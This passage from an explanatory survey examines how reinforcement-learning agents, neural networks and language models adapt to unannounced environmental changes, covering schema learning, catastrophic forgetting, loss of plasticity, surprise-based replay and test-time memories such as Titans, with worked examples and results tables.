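The gap is large, even though the researchers averaged only the best two of A3C's five training runs, which favored A3C. But A3C had trained for just 200,000 frames, and there is no score for it on the standard game. A low score on an altered version could therefore mean that A3C failed to adapt, or that it had never learned to play well.

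In another test, the colour of a brick determined whether hitting it gained or lost a point, and all the bad bricks moved to one side of the screen. The Schema Network scored 5.8, against −3.8 for A3C with images only. An earlier draft of *Schema Networks* gives scores of 6.3 and 6.0, with the same description of A3C's training. A3C's results seem to have varied too much between attempts for this test to prove much.

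More importantly, the altered games followed the same rules as the original. The Schema Network kept playing well because its old schemas were still true, and it learned nothing new. Its learning method would also struggle with real surprises. It adds one schema at a time and accepts only schemas that are never wrong on the training data. This works only if the same situation never has two different outcomes, so the researchers removed such contradictions beforehand. For a robot that can't sense water, removing them would delete the evidence that something had changed.

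A follow-up, *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), transferred schemas from Breakout with one ball to Breakout with two and kept a similar average score. In some episodes the agent could not clear the screen, because after breaking through to the top wall it no longer predicted any reward and so had no goal to plan for.

Deep reinforcement learning agents struggle with altered games even after long training. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents that had trained for 200 million frames per game, a thousand times as many as A3C had. Most of the alterations made the games easier. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the cars stood still. Every type of agent still did worse overall across the 17 games. In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball,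 and agents had learned to judge the ball's position from the paddle, so they missed the ball when the opponent stopped moving. The 128 people in an online study coped far better with such changes.

The results partly support symbolic methods, though explicit objects don't seem to be the only route to robust play. According to *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced the altered games, agents that combine neural networks with explicit rules have separate skills that are easy to adjust. In the 2025 tests, SCoBots, which turn the screen into a list of objects before deciding what to do, had the smallest drop, about 20 percent. However, IMPALA, a deep learning agent without explicit objects but with a more complex network than most of the others, still scored above expert humans on average in the altered games.

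### Agents that get no warning

All of those agents played with fixed knowledge. Fewer experiments change the rules and let the agent keep learning, and no study appears to test the schema mechanism and a TD learner on the same change.

*Active inference* (2019) gives an idea of the delay for TD learners alone. It used a small grid world in which a goal and a hazard swapped places without warning. Q-learning, a TD method that learns a value for each action in each state, performed badly for about 40 episodes after the swap. An agent that kept counts of past rewards took longer to recover after each further swap because its counts kept growing, the same problem the coin-tossing agent had.

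The nearest thing to a direct comparison is WorldCloner, which Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, built from a rule learner and a neural network. Each rule consists of an action, its effect, and a range of values for each feature of the situation, such as the robot's position. After every action the program compares what happened with its rules:

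- If a rule predicted the effect, nothing changes.
- If the effect is familiar but the situation lies outside the rule's range, the program widens the range.
- If a rule covers the situation but predicted a different effect, the program splits the rule's range to exclude this case and records the new effect.
- If no rule fits at all, the program writes a new one for exactly this situation.

One failed prediction is enough to change the rules, as in surprise-based learning. The neural network chooses the actions. When a rule fails after deployment, the program uses the corrected rules to simulate the changed world. The network practises in this simulation as well as in the real environment, so it needs fewer real attempts.

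The researchers compared WorldCloner with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method without a world model, and with DreamerV2, whose neural world model also lets it practise in simulation. The test worlds were small grids with a goal. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, a doctoral thesis, reports the results for three changes:

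| Unannounced change | Result |
|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | DreamerV2 adapted first, then WorldCloner, then PPO |
| Deadly lava becomes safe, which opens a shortcut | WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO, and DreamerV2 never found the shortcut |
| Safe lava becomes harmful | WorldCloner and DreamerV2 adapted equally fast, and PPO never fully recovered |

The 2023 paper concludes that the symbolic model helps an agent adapt more efficiently than neural methods do. The thesis supports that conclusion for PPO, but the results against DreamerV2 are closer to even, and each figure averages only three runs. The comparison also can't separate the effect of rules from that of TD errors, because WorldCloner uses PPO to choose its actions. The advantage over PPO may come from having any model of the world, whether symbolic or neural.

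Both kinds of learner will tend to miss improvements in places they have stopped visiting if they learn only from surprises. An agent that has learned to avoid lava, for example, gets no prediction error when the lava becomes safe, because it never steps there. In another of Balloch's experiments, which used eleven exploration methods, some agents discovered a shortcut of this kind and others never did.

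Telling an agent that its environment has changed does not always help. *NS-Gym* (2025), a set of test environments, compares agents that are notified of a change with agents that aren't. In one environment, a deep Q-learning agent averaged between −0.80 and −0.90 even when notified. AlphaZero, which uses a model to search ahead, averaged −0.18, 0.80 and 0.98 for three sizes of change. This makes sense because an agent that stores only values must still learn new values from experience.

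### Language models under unannounced changes

When language-model agents respond to a surprise within one session, only their context changes, so they are neither schema learners nor TD learners. They can, however, write down a theory of what went wrong.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested seven language models on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. They took a successful solution, found an assumption behind it, and broke that assumption without changing the instructions. For example, if the solution saved a file in a certain folder, they could make the folder read-only. They kept only changes that an agent could still work around. On one set of 140 tasks, the average success rate fell from 84.1 to 53.4 percent, and GPT-5.5's rate fell from 97.0 to 74.5 percent.

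The agents usually noticed that something was wrong. Another language model read the records and judged how far each agent had got:

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised its strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Weaker agents often repeated the command that had just failed. When the instructions described the change but didn't explain how to deal with it, the agents regained an average of 71.7 percent of the lost performance. So most of the difficulty was in working out what had changed, and the rest was in acting on it.

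Ordinary training raised a small model's success on unchanged tasks from 36.3 to 56.9 percent, but on changed tasks only from 7.1 to 11.1 percent. When half of the training tasks contained such changes, success on new changed tasks reached 29.5 percent. It rose to 37.9 percent when the model also had to label each action by its purpose, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising. Apparently, an agent can learn from particular surprises and also learn to respond better to surprise in general.

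In those tasks, a failed command at least produced an error message. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) covers a less obvious kind of change. An agent repeatedly saw a set of numbers and chose one of four actions. A hidden rule determined the best action from a few of those numbers. Before each batch of decisions, the agent could test cases of its own design. At some point the rule changed without warning. One of the relevant numbers stopped mattering, another took its place, and a third began to have the opposite effect. The only clues were lower scores and different test results.

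The eight models scored between 8.1 and 67.3 percent, where random choices earn 0 and perfect choices earn 100. The average rose by 6.2 points when the rule stayed fixed, and by 9.4 when the agents could still see the results of past decisions. More testing did not guarantee a higher score. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash tried about 113 cases per episode and scored 52.9 percent, while Gemini 3.8 Flash tried about 88 and scored 67.3. The four highest-scoring models ranked in the same order on correctly identifying what had changed.

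People seemed to be better at this in 2025. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let 517 people and five leading AI models explore 43 small grid worlds without a goal. In one type of task, they then had to report when the world first stopped following its old rules. People did substantially better across the benchmark, and the researchers attribute the gap to how the models explored and how they revised their beliefs. Newer models may have narrowed it.

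### Schemas learned from prediction errors

Bein and Niv (2025), in *Schemas, reinforcement learning and the medial prefrontal cortex*, propose that the brain may use prediction errors to learn schemas. This would combine schemas and numerical corrections, which have so far appeared as alternatives. Their schemas are larger than Drescher's. One example is everything a person knows about eating in a restaurant, including the usual order of events and what to do at each stage.

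The errors in question are mostly state prediction errors, which occur when one situation leads to another that the learner did not expect. A bad meal produces a reward prediction error, which may change where somebody eats next time but hardly changes their idea of what a restaurant is. A restaurant where diners pay before they order would produce a state prediction error, which could change the schema itself.

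Bein and Niv cite experiments in which blocking occurred between neutral events, without any reward. People also tend to remember events that broke a pattern better than events that fitted it. The rival explanation is that the brain keeps track of what usually happens together, without comparing it to a prediction. Bein and Niv leave open whether prediction errors alone drive learning or whether this tracking also contributes. Most of the evidence comes from simple associations learned over a few sessions, and knowledge built up over years may be harder to change.

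Their proposal also covers how new schemas are created. In latent cause inference, a learner sorts its observations into groups and assumes that each group has a hidden cause. After a small error, the learner adjusts its expectations for the current group. If an observation is different enough, the learner starts a new group and leaves the old one intact. For the gripper robot, a long run of slips could start a new group with its own value for gripping, while the value for dry objects stayed the same. Such a group resembles a synthetic item, but an ordinary TD learner could do the learning within each group.

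Samiei, Precup and Richards argue in *The Schema Spectrum* that memories range from detailed to abstract within a single network. They see schemas as the abstract end of this range and doubt that they are a separate kind of knowledge. Large language models show similar behaviour without built-in schemas. They quickly learn information that fits what they already know and sometimes distort information that conflicts with it. The analogy is plausible, but it does not show that a network can add an exception with as little disruption to its existing knowledge as a schema learner.

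### Combining rules with numerical learning

One way to combine the two approaches is to try the simplest response first. Burachas, Grigsby and colleagues propose this in *Metacognitive Mechanisms for Novelty Processing*, developed in a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. After a large prediction error, the agent first checks whether it has misjudged the current situation. If the error persists, it adjusts the parameters of its model. It rebuilds the model, for example by adding a new schema, only if that also fails. The researchers suggest using Bayesian surprise to measure how much each kind of belief has changed. The gripper robot would look at the object again, then lower its estimate of success, and finally add a condition for water. The researchers gave no test results with the proposal.

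Other researchers have tested hybrids in which logical rules describe the possible states and actions while a TD method learns the values. The rules are written in answer set programming, which lets a solver find every situation consistent with them. In *Answer Set Programming for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2017), the map changed after 5,000 episodes. The hybrids then improved faster than Q-learning and SARSA, a closely related TD method, because they reused the values they had learned on the previous map. *A method for the online construction of the set of states* (2017) also found faster improvement after a change, but its plain Q-learning agent started from scratch each time.

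That makes it difficult to credit the rules, because an agent that keeps its values has a head start over one that deletes them, whether or not it uses logic. *Heuristics, Answer Set Programming and Markov Decision Process* (2019) reports the opposite outcome on a spatial puzzle that changed after 2,000 interactions. The hybrid kept its old values and never found the best solution to the new puzzle, while Q-learning reset its values and found it. Keeping old values helped when the new problem resembled the old one but otherwise hindered learning. A hybrid that stored separate values for each hidden condition could avoid having to keep or delete all of them, but it would first have to recognise which condition it was in.

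## Forgetting and loss of plasticity in neural networks

When the gripper robot learned about wet objects, its estimate for dry ones also fell because the two estimates shared a weight. In most neural networks, nearly every weight affects nearly every prediction, so this kind of interference is hard to avoid.

### How new learning overwrites old knowledge

Suppose a robot estimates how much extra grip force an object needs:

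extra force = *a* × smooth + *b* × heavy

The inputs "smooth" and "heavy" are each 1 or 0, and both weights start at 0. The robot first trains on glass jars, which are smooth and heavy and need 1 unit of extra force. Both weights contribute to every jar estimate, so they rise together until each is 0.5 and their sum gives the correct estimate.

The robot then trains only on plastic cups, which are smooth but light and need no extra force. Its first estimate for a cup is 0.5, which is too high. With a step size of 0.1, each cup lowers *a* by a tenth of its current value. After 10 cups, the estimate for jars has fallen from 1 to 0.67. After 50 cups it is 0.5, and the robot drops its jars.

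Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, which measures how wrong the current predictions are. While the robot trains on cups, the loss is *a*²/2. It has no term for jars, so nothing stops the jar estimate from getting worse. The network could predict both objects correctly with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, but cups are never heavy, so training on them never changes *b*.

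Severe cases of this are called catastrophic forgetting. The damage depends on shared weights. If cups weren't smooth, they would share no weight with jars, and training on cups wouldn't harm what the network had learned about jars.

### Three kinds of protection

**Penalties** discourage changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known method, estimates how important each weight was and makes important ones costlier to move. In the example, both weights matter equally for jars, so the loss for cups might become

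*a*²/2 + (*a* − 0.5)²/2 + (*b* − 0.5)²/2

Training now settles at *a* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.5, which gives 0.75 for jars and 0.25 for cups, and both are wrong. With a stronger penalty, the robot would retain more of what it knew about jars but learn less about cups. No penalty strength makes both predictions right, because the penalty also discourages the rise in *b* that this requires.

**Replay** restores the missing data by training on stored examples. If the robot trains on one stored jar after every cup, the estimate for jars dips to 0.88 and then recovers, and after 100 cups both estimates are within 0.01 of the right values. Replay takes extra computation and has the same storage and privacy problems as DQN's buffer, but the buffer can be fairly small. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018), an agent trained for 900 million frames forgot only slightly more with a buffer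 of 5 million than with one of 450 million. But because a network trains on stored examples repeatedly, it can overfit to them. For the same reason, stored examples with wrong labels do severe harm, according to *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2022).

**Separate or frozen parts** prevent new learning from changing old weights. The robot could freeze *a* and *b* and add a weight of −0.5 that it uses only for cups. It would forget nothing, but it would need more weights for each new task and would have to know which task it faced. *Learning offline* (2021), a review of replay in brains and machines, adds that separating tasks gives up shared knowledge that can speed up learning on similar tasks.

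Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, compared such methods on a language model called T5, which learned 15 text tasks one after another. Some of the scores come from earlier papers. These are the average accuracies on all 15 tasks at the end:

| Method | Kind of protection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in sequence | None | 7.4% |
| EWC | Penalty | 44.8% |
| O-LoRA | New weights per task, with a penalty on overlap | 68.8% |
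| Random replay | Replay | 69.1% |
| Progressive Prompts | Separate part per task | 78.4% |
| Training on all tasks together | Not continual | 76.3% |

Progressive Prompts did best, but someone has to tell it which task each input belongs to, even in use.

### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose plasticity, its ability to learn new things. This is different from forgetting, which is a loss of performance on old inputs. A network that has lost plasticity may still perform well on those.

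The best-known experiments are in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), which turned ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks. In each task, a network had to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. It made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and was then tested on 200 others. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in scores meant the network was getting worse at learning. Networks scored up to 88 percent on early tasks. By the 2,000th, they did little better than a simple linear network, and some did worse.

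In a second experiment, a larger network learned 5 classes of images, then 10, and so on up to 100. It kept training on the old classes, so forgetting couldn't explain a poor result. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes, but after 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 percent lower.

The third experiment used a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk with the reinforcement learning method PPO. The floor's friction changed every 2 million steps. The robot did well until the first change, then did worse after each one. Even when the friction never changed, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed.

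Many units in these networks had become dormant, or inactive for almost every input. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If this happens for every input to the network, the gradient for the unit's incoming weights is also zero, so ordinary training can't make it active again.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, recycles the least useful units. After each ordinary update, it does the following in every layer:

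1. It updates each unit's utility, a running average of how much the unit contributes to the next layer:

   utility ← 0.99 × utility + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

2. It adds a tiny fraction of the number of mature units to a counter. A unit is mature once it has gone through a set number of updates.
3. When the counter passes 1, it selects the mature unit with the lowest utility.
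4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't disturb existing predictions.
5. It sets the unit's age and utility to zero. The unit is then safe from replacement until it matures.

With 512 units and a replacement fraction of 0.00001, continual backpropagation replaces about one unit every 200 updates. It removed the loss of plasticity in the 100-class experiment and gave the best results on the ImageNet tasks. A simple penalty on large weights also helped a good deal. In the walking robot experiment, continual backpropagation had to be combined with a small penalty of this kind, because on its own it was very sensitive to its settings.

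### What later experiments changed

These networks were small by current standards, and none of them processed language. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens per language, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was new to it, and measured how quickly it learned.

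All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, though the effect was small enough for differences between the other languages to hide it at times. The smallest models declined straight after the first cycle and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula for when the decline begins:

*T* = 0.000013 × *P*<sup>0.83</sup>

Here *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and *P* is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary. With the unrounded exponent of 0.8269, a model with a billion parameters would begin to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with 100 billion parameters after about 80 trillion. The larger model, however, is some 300 times the size of the largest one tested. If the formula holds, large models would still eventually decline, but they could learn for a long time before this became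 a practical problem.

The decline also appeared in models that read all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of task are not its only cause. Dormant units don't fully explain the decline either. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95 percent of the units in one layer went dormant. But the 12-million-parameter model declined more than any of the three that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues examined closely, even though its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle.

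This agrees with earlier findings by Lyle and colleagues. As *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) summarises them, the number of dead units is an unreliable guide to lost plasticity, which can have several independent causes. *SingularClip* (2026) lists two other causes. Optimisers (the programs that turn gradients into updates) keep averages of past gradients, which can point the wrong way after a change, and the effective learning rate can fall during training. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), dormant units built up under PPO in many environments, but two environments had almost none.

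Resetting units still works well where dormancy is the problem. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) tested a gentler version on simulated walking robots. Both this method and continual backpropagation kept the share of dormant units nearly flat for 400 million steps. With the standard optimiser Adam, the share kept rising, and rose faster at about the time the robots' performance fell. The utility formula needs adjusting for other types of unit. Vitchutripop and colleagues used units whose output levels off at −1 and 1. A unit stuck at either end has a large output but can hardly learn, so they changed the formula to favour units with more room to change.

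### Is forgetting curable?

Sutton, who co-wrote the 2024 study, told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". He proposes that the network learn a separate step size for each weight from experience, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. The algorithm would also keep adding new random units and testing whether they help, as continual backpropagation does.

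The jars and cups show why he wants both. A tiny step size for *a* would protect the estimate for jars, but it would also stop the robot from learning about cups, because *a* is the only weight in the estimate for cups. A new unit that responds only to smooth, light objects would solve this.

Each part has some evidence behind it. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) tested IDBD, a method Sutton published in 1992. It raises a weight's step size when successive updates go in the same direction and lowers it when they alternate. On a small problem where some of the correct weights stayed constant and others kept flipping sign, IDBD learned low step sizes for the constant ones and kept the others high. But the evidence for continual backpropagation is about plasticity. The 100-class experiment did not test forgetting, because the network kept seeing its old classes. Neither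 result shows a large network keeping knowledge it no longer practises.

Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at the company Oak Lab, added that the method can't simply be applied to an existing model, because a network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else. Sutton said they hope to combine the two parts in the next couple of years, so the claim is closer to a research plan than a result.

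Other researchers have found that large models can forget surprisingly little without any of this. Chatbot makers commonly adapt a model either by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate given answers, or by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards for its own answers. *RL's Razor* (2025) found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, and the amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's outputs had moved from the original model's. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models and traced it to training on the model's own answers. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), large pretrained models that control robots learned tasks in sequence by reinforcement learning with little forgetting. Forgetting returned when the researchers removed any one ingredient, such as the pretraining.

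The likely explanation is that the two kinds of training differ in how surprising the answers are to the model. Supervised fine-tuning makes a given answer more probable even if it was very improbable under the model, which can take a large change. Training on the model's own answers takes a smaller change because they were already fairly probable. This is a problem for an agent that is supposed to learn most from what it least expected, since those lessons may also cause the most forgetting.

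Reinforcement learning may be a slower way to train a model. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that it preserved more of a model's internal circuits but took longer to teach the model science questions. Chen and colleagues, however, found that models trained with it learned new tasks at least as well. These results suggest that forgetting is not inevitable, and they make it less likely that reducing it requires new algorithms.

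### Choosing what to replay by surprise

Replay works with existing models, but a small buffer can't keep everything. SuRe, the method Hazard and colleagues proposed, keeps the examples that surprised the model most. For a text *z* of *T* tokens, its score is

*s*(*z*) = −(1/*T*) Σ ln P(*z*<sub>t</sub> | everything before it)

This is Shannon surprise averaged over the tokens, although the researchers call it Bayesian surprise. In the main version, the model scores every text in a new dataset before training on it, and the highest-scoring texts go into the buffer. The buffer holds 2 percent of all the data, with an equal quota for each task.

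SuRe's second component is a pair of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. The fast adapter trains on new and replayed texts. The slow one follows it:

slow ← 0.995 × slow + 0.005 × fast

The slow adapter averages roughly the last 200 versions of the fast one, so brief swings have little effect on it. Only the slow adapter is active when the model is used. Raising the averaging coefficient from 0.995 to 0.999 made the slow adapter lag too far behind, and accuracy on the 15 tasks fell from 75.8 to 58.1 percent.

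On those tasks, random replay reached 69.1 percent accuracy. Choosing by surprise raised it to 72.1 percent, and the slow adapter raised it to 75.1. The gains were much smaller on an easier benchmark with four tasks, where the corresponding accuracies were 76.9, 77.2 and 78.1 percent.

However, ordinary random replay had no quotas, so some tasks may have filled more of its buffer than others. Hazard and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison on the 15 tasks, with 300 stored texts and one replayed text for every two new ones. Here, the methods with quotas added texts to the buffer after training on each task:

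| What the buffer keeps | Fast adapter only | With slow adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Random texts, no quotas | 71.0% | not tested |
| Random texts, equal quotas | 73.4% | 74.8% |
| Most surprising texts, equal quotas | 74.2% | 76.1% |

With the fast adapter alone, most of the gain came from the quotas and the timing, and surprise added less than one point. Random selection did slightly better than surprise-based selection with 150 stored texts, but surprise-based selection was 1.5 points better with 1,500. When the model continued its general training on five subjects, such as biology and philosophy, the two methods performed almost equally well. A preliminary test on the larger model Llama 3.1 8B showed a much bigger gain on the 15 tasks, from 50.5 to 68.5 percent, but it used only one order of the tasks.

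### Useful examples or noisy ones

An example can surprise a model because the model has not learned it yet or because it cannot be learned. In *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) made 5 percent of the training data random junk. Ranking the examples by perplexity, which rises with average Shannon surprise, put the junk above all the genuine examples. A buffer that kept the most surprising texts would have filled up with junk.

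Earlier tests of surprise-based replay had gone badly. In *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?*, Araujo, Balabin and colleagues (2022) trained a model on five text classification datasets, showing it each example once. Accuracy was 71.0 percent when the stored examples were chosen at random, 63.7 percent when those with the highest loss were kept, and 60.9 percent when examples were chosen by jumps in the model's uncertainty. The last two methods filled their buffers with examples from recent tasks, which SuRe's quotas would have prevented. But the model also forgot much of what it had learned on tasks with plenty of stored examples, and the researchers suspected that those examples were atypical. On question answering, most of the methods did about equally well.

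In *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024) found that an image-classification network first forgot the hardest examples, which it had learned last. Replay worked best with examples learned at middling speed, because the network remembered the easiest ones without replay and tended to forget the hardest even with it. With a buffer of 4 percent, this method reached 71.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.0 for choosing examples at random and 64.3 for choosing the examples the network was least certain about.

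A better signal may be how much an example's surprise has risen since the model learned it. Suppose a garbled text had a loss of 5 at the end of the model's first training and still does, while the loss on a useful text has risen from 0.5 to 2. The useful text would be selected because its loss has risen more, even though it is still lower. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this difference to score old examples as a language model learned legal texts or German. They scored new examples by how much the model could still learn from them, and at each step they trained on the highest-scoring examples, old or new.

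On legal texts, this method cut forgetting by 43 percent compared with devoting a fixed 10 percent of training to replay, and the model learned the new material equally well. The share of replay began at zero and rose as forgetting appeared, reaching 19 to 32 percent late in training, depending on the run. When the share was fixed in advance, however, choosing old examples by score worked about as well as choosing them at random. Surprise seems more useful for deciding how much to replay than for deciding which examples to replay.

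This method would be hard to use in a deployed agent. To score the new examples, Thede and colleagues first trained another model on the new data until it stopped improving, and an agent cannot do that with data it has not yet received.

### From task sequences to a continuous stream

A sequence of separate tasks lets researchers measure forgetting and plasticity one at a time, because they know when each task ended and can test it again later. Many remedies also depend on knowing when tasks change. SuRe needs task boundaries to set its quotas. Dohare and colleagues reset the output weights at every new ImageNet task, and they acknowledge that this gave the network information about when changes happened. Hacohen and Tuytelaars's method needs several passes through the data to measure learning speed, so it can't work if each example arrives only once.

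Dohare and colleagues also ran a test closer to real use. They showed a network 60,000 images of handwritten digits, one at a time, and then scrambled the pixels in a new way. They repeated this up to 800 times without signaling the changes to the network. Its performance rose from task to task at first and then steadily fell, so loss of plasticity doesn't depend on repeated passes through the data or on announced changes. Each change was still total and sudden, though, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that such abrupt changes are common in this research but uncommon in practice.

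Benchmarks also usually count every past task equally, although only some old conditions matter in use, such as the product configurations still running at Bosch. In a benchmark, the next example doesn't depend on what the network has learned, whereas an agent's behaviour affects what it sees. A robot that has forgotten how to hold jars may start to avoid them and so never correct its mistake, like the agents that kept away from lava after it became safe.

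## Memories written when a model is surprised

Engineers can leave most of a network unchanged and add a separate memory that changes while the model is in use, instead of relying on replay. Several recent designs use surprise to control what goes into this memory.

### A memory made of weights

Most language models are Transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to compare each token with all the earlier ones in the context. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation needed for this comparison. Recurrent networks instead compress all the earlier text into a state of fixed size, which takes less computation but loses detail.

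One kind of test-time training makes that state a small neural network. Each new input updates the small network's weights with a step of gradient descent, while the rest of the model stays fixed. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes a memory of this kind in which surprising inputs cause larger changes.

The memory, M, stores pairs. For each input x<sub>t</sub>, the model multiplies x<sub>t</sub> by two matrices to get a key k<sub>t</sub> and a value v<sub>t</sub>. The key works like the label on a folder and the value like its contents. When the memory receives the key, it should return the value, so its loss is the squared distance between the two:

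ℓ(M; x<sub>t</sub>) = ‖M(k<sub>t</sub>) − v<sub>t</sub>‖²

The measure of surprise is the gradient of this loss with respect to the memory's weights, written ∇ℓ. It is zero if the memory already returns the right value, and it generally grows with the error. The full update has two steps:

S<sub>t</sub> = η<sub>t</sub> S<sub>t−1</sub> − θ<sub>t</sub> ∇ℓ(M<sub>t−1</sub>; x<sub>t</sub>)

M<sub>t</sub> = (1 − α<sub>t</sub>) M<sub>t−1</sub> + S<sub>t</sub>

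The symbols have new meanings here. θ controls how strongly the new surprise counts. η controls how much of the previous change, S<sub>t−1</sub>, carries over. Engineers call this carry-over momentum, and in Titans it acts as lingering surprise. α, the forgetting gate, ranges from 0, which keeps the whole memory, to 1, which erases it. The model computes all three from each input, so it can drop the lingering surprise when the subject changes. To read from the memory, it uses a third matrix to turn the current input into a query, then passes the query through M without changing any weights.

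Ordinary training before deployment sets the three matrices and the parts that compute α, η and θ. After that, only the memory's weights change.

A memory with a single parameter *m* is enough to show one step. It returns *m* × *k* for a key *k*. Let *m* = 0.5 with no lingering surprise, and set θ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and α = 0.1. An input arrives with key 1 and value 1.5:

∇ℓ = 2*k*(*mk* − *v*) = 2 × (0.5 − 1.5) = −2

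S = 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.2

new *m* = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.65

The memory now returns 0.65, which is closer to 1.5. Suppose the next input has key 1 and value 0.65, exactly what the memory returns. The gradient is zero because the input is not surprising, but half of the old S remains. So *m* becomes 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 = 0.685, which is even closer to 1.5.

Behrouz and colleagues added momentum so that the memory would also store important information that follows a surprising moment. In the example, though, momentum keeps writing the surprising input and gives no extra weight to the one after it. The model would write the later input more strongly only if it also raised θ.

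Without momentum and forgetting, the one-parameter memory follows the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with the key as the cue and the value as the reward. It therefore also overreacts to outliers. The model could learn to lower θ for them, but only if its training data contained similar outliers.

The tested models had 170 million to 760 million parameters. They did better than several recurrent designs and Transformers with the same context window, and they could find a piece of information in texts of more than 2 million tokens.

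### What a second team could reproduce

Google had released no code for Titans when Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own version in *Titans Revisited*. The published description left out the number of layers and attention heads, and didn't make clear whether the model, which reads a text in chunks, should base its predictions on every chunk or only the last. Most importantly, the original experiments had not isolated how much the updates during use contributed.

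The team tried several ways to fill these gaps and compared the results with standard models of similar size:

| Task and measure | Standard model | Titans | Titans, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in hidden words, accuracy | 5.58% | 5.51% | 5.39% |
| Recommending films, mean reciprocal rank | 0.445 | 0.437 | 0.342 |

Mean reciprocal rank is 1 if the right film always comes first in the list and 0.5 if it always comes second. The memory clearly improved the film rankings, but mostly by offsetting the harm from cutting the input into chunks. The memory on its own slightly beat two standard models at forecasting the temperature of electrical transformers, though its errors were larger than those in the original paper.

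In the test most relevant to deployed agents, Di Nepi and colleagues trained the model on 30 percent of a collection of news articles, froze everything except the memory, and let the memory keep updating. After 50 passes, the scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and then they slowly got worse. This may be because the frozen matrices keep producing the same keys and values while the memory changes.

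This is harder than recalling an earlier part of the same text, which Titans was mainly built to do, and the models were small. Still, the result provides no evidence that such a memory can accumulate lasting knowledge on its own.

### A retrieval result that came from a scoring error

A memory of fixed size tends to lose exact details. SR-TTT, a design by Swamynathan V P, adds a cache that stores the most surprising tokens exactly, roughly those with an error above the 95th percentile. In the usual test, a model reads a long text containing a hidden "needle", such as a pass key, and must retrieve it at the end. In March 2026, the first version of the SR-TTT paper reported that the cache raised the share of needles retrieved by up to 23 percentage points.

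Swamynathan (2026) withdrew that claim in *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval*. After each token, a language model predicts the next one. If the answer is 3 8 2, the score for the 3 should come from the prediction just before the answer begins. The code used the prediction one position later, after the model had read the 3, so the model only had to repeat the token it had just read. To confirm this, Swamynathan trained a model on texts that contained no trace of the answer, and under the faulty scoring it reached 100 percent accuracy within 100 training steps. The cache had a separate flaw that let the model see later tokens, including the answer.

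With these errors fixed, none of the three models tested retrieved a complete eight-digit key in 2,250 trials. Two of the models had a cache and one did not.

The surprise score was biased by position. At the beginning of a text, the memory has not learned anything yet, so every token produces a large error and the key does not stand out. When the key was a tenth of the way into the text, the cache held at most 1 percent of the key's digits. When the key was halfway through the longer texts, the cache held 49 to 66 percent. A newly deployed agent could have the same problem, since almost everything it meets at first is surprising.

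Better storage alone would not have made the method work. When Swamynathan put every digit into the cache by hand, the best model chose the right digit only 17.4 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The cache did not record the digits' order.

Swamynathan suspects that Titans has a similar bias, because its gradient grows with the same kind of error. Titans has no cut-off, so early inputs would probably all receive large writes instead of being left out. Nobody has measured this, and the SR-TTT models had only 15.8 million parameters.

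### Remembering instructions during a long wait

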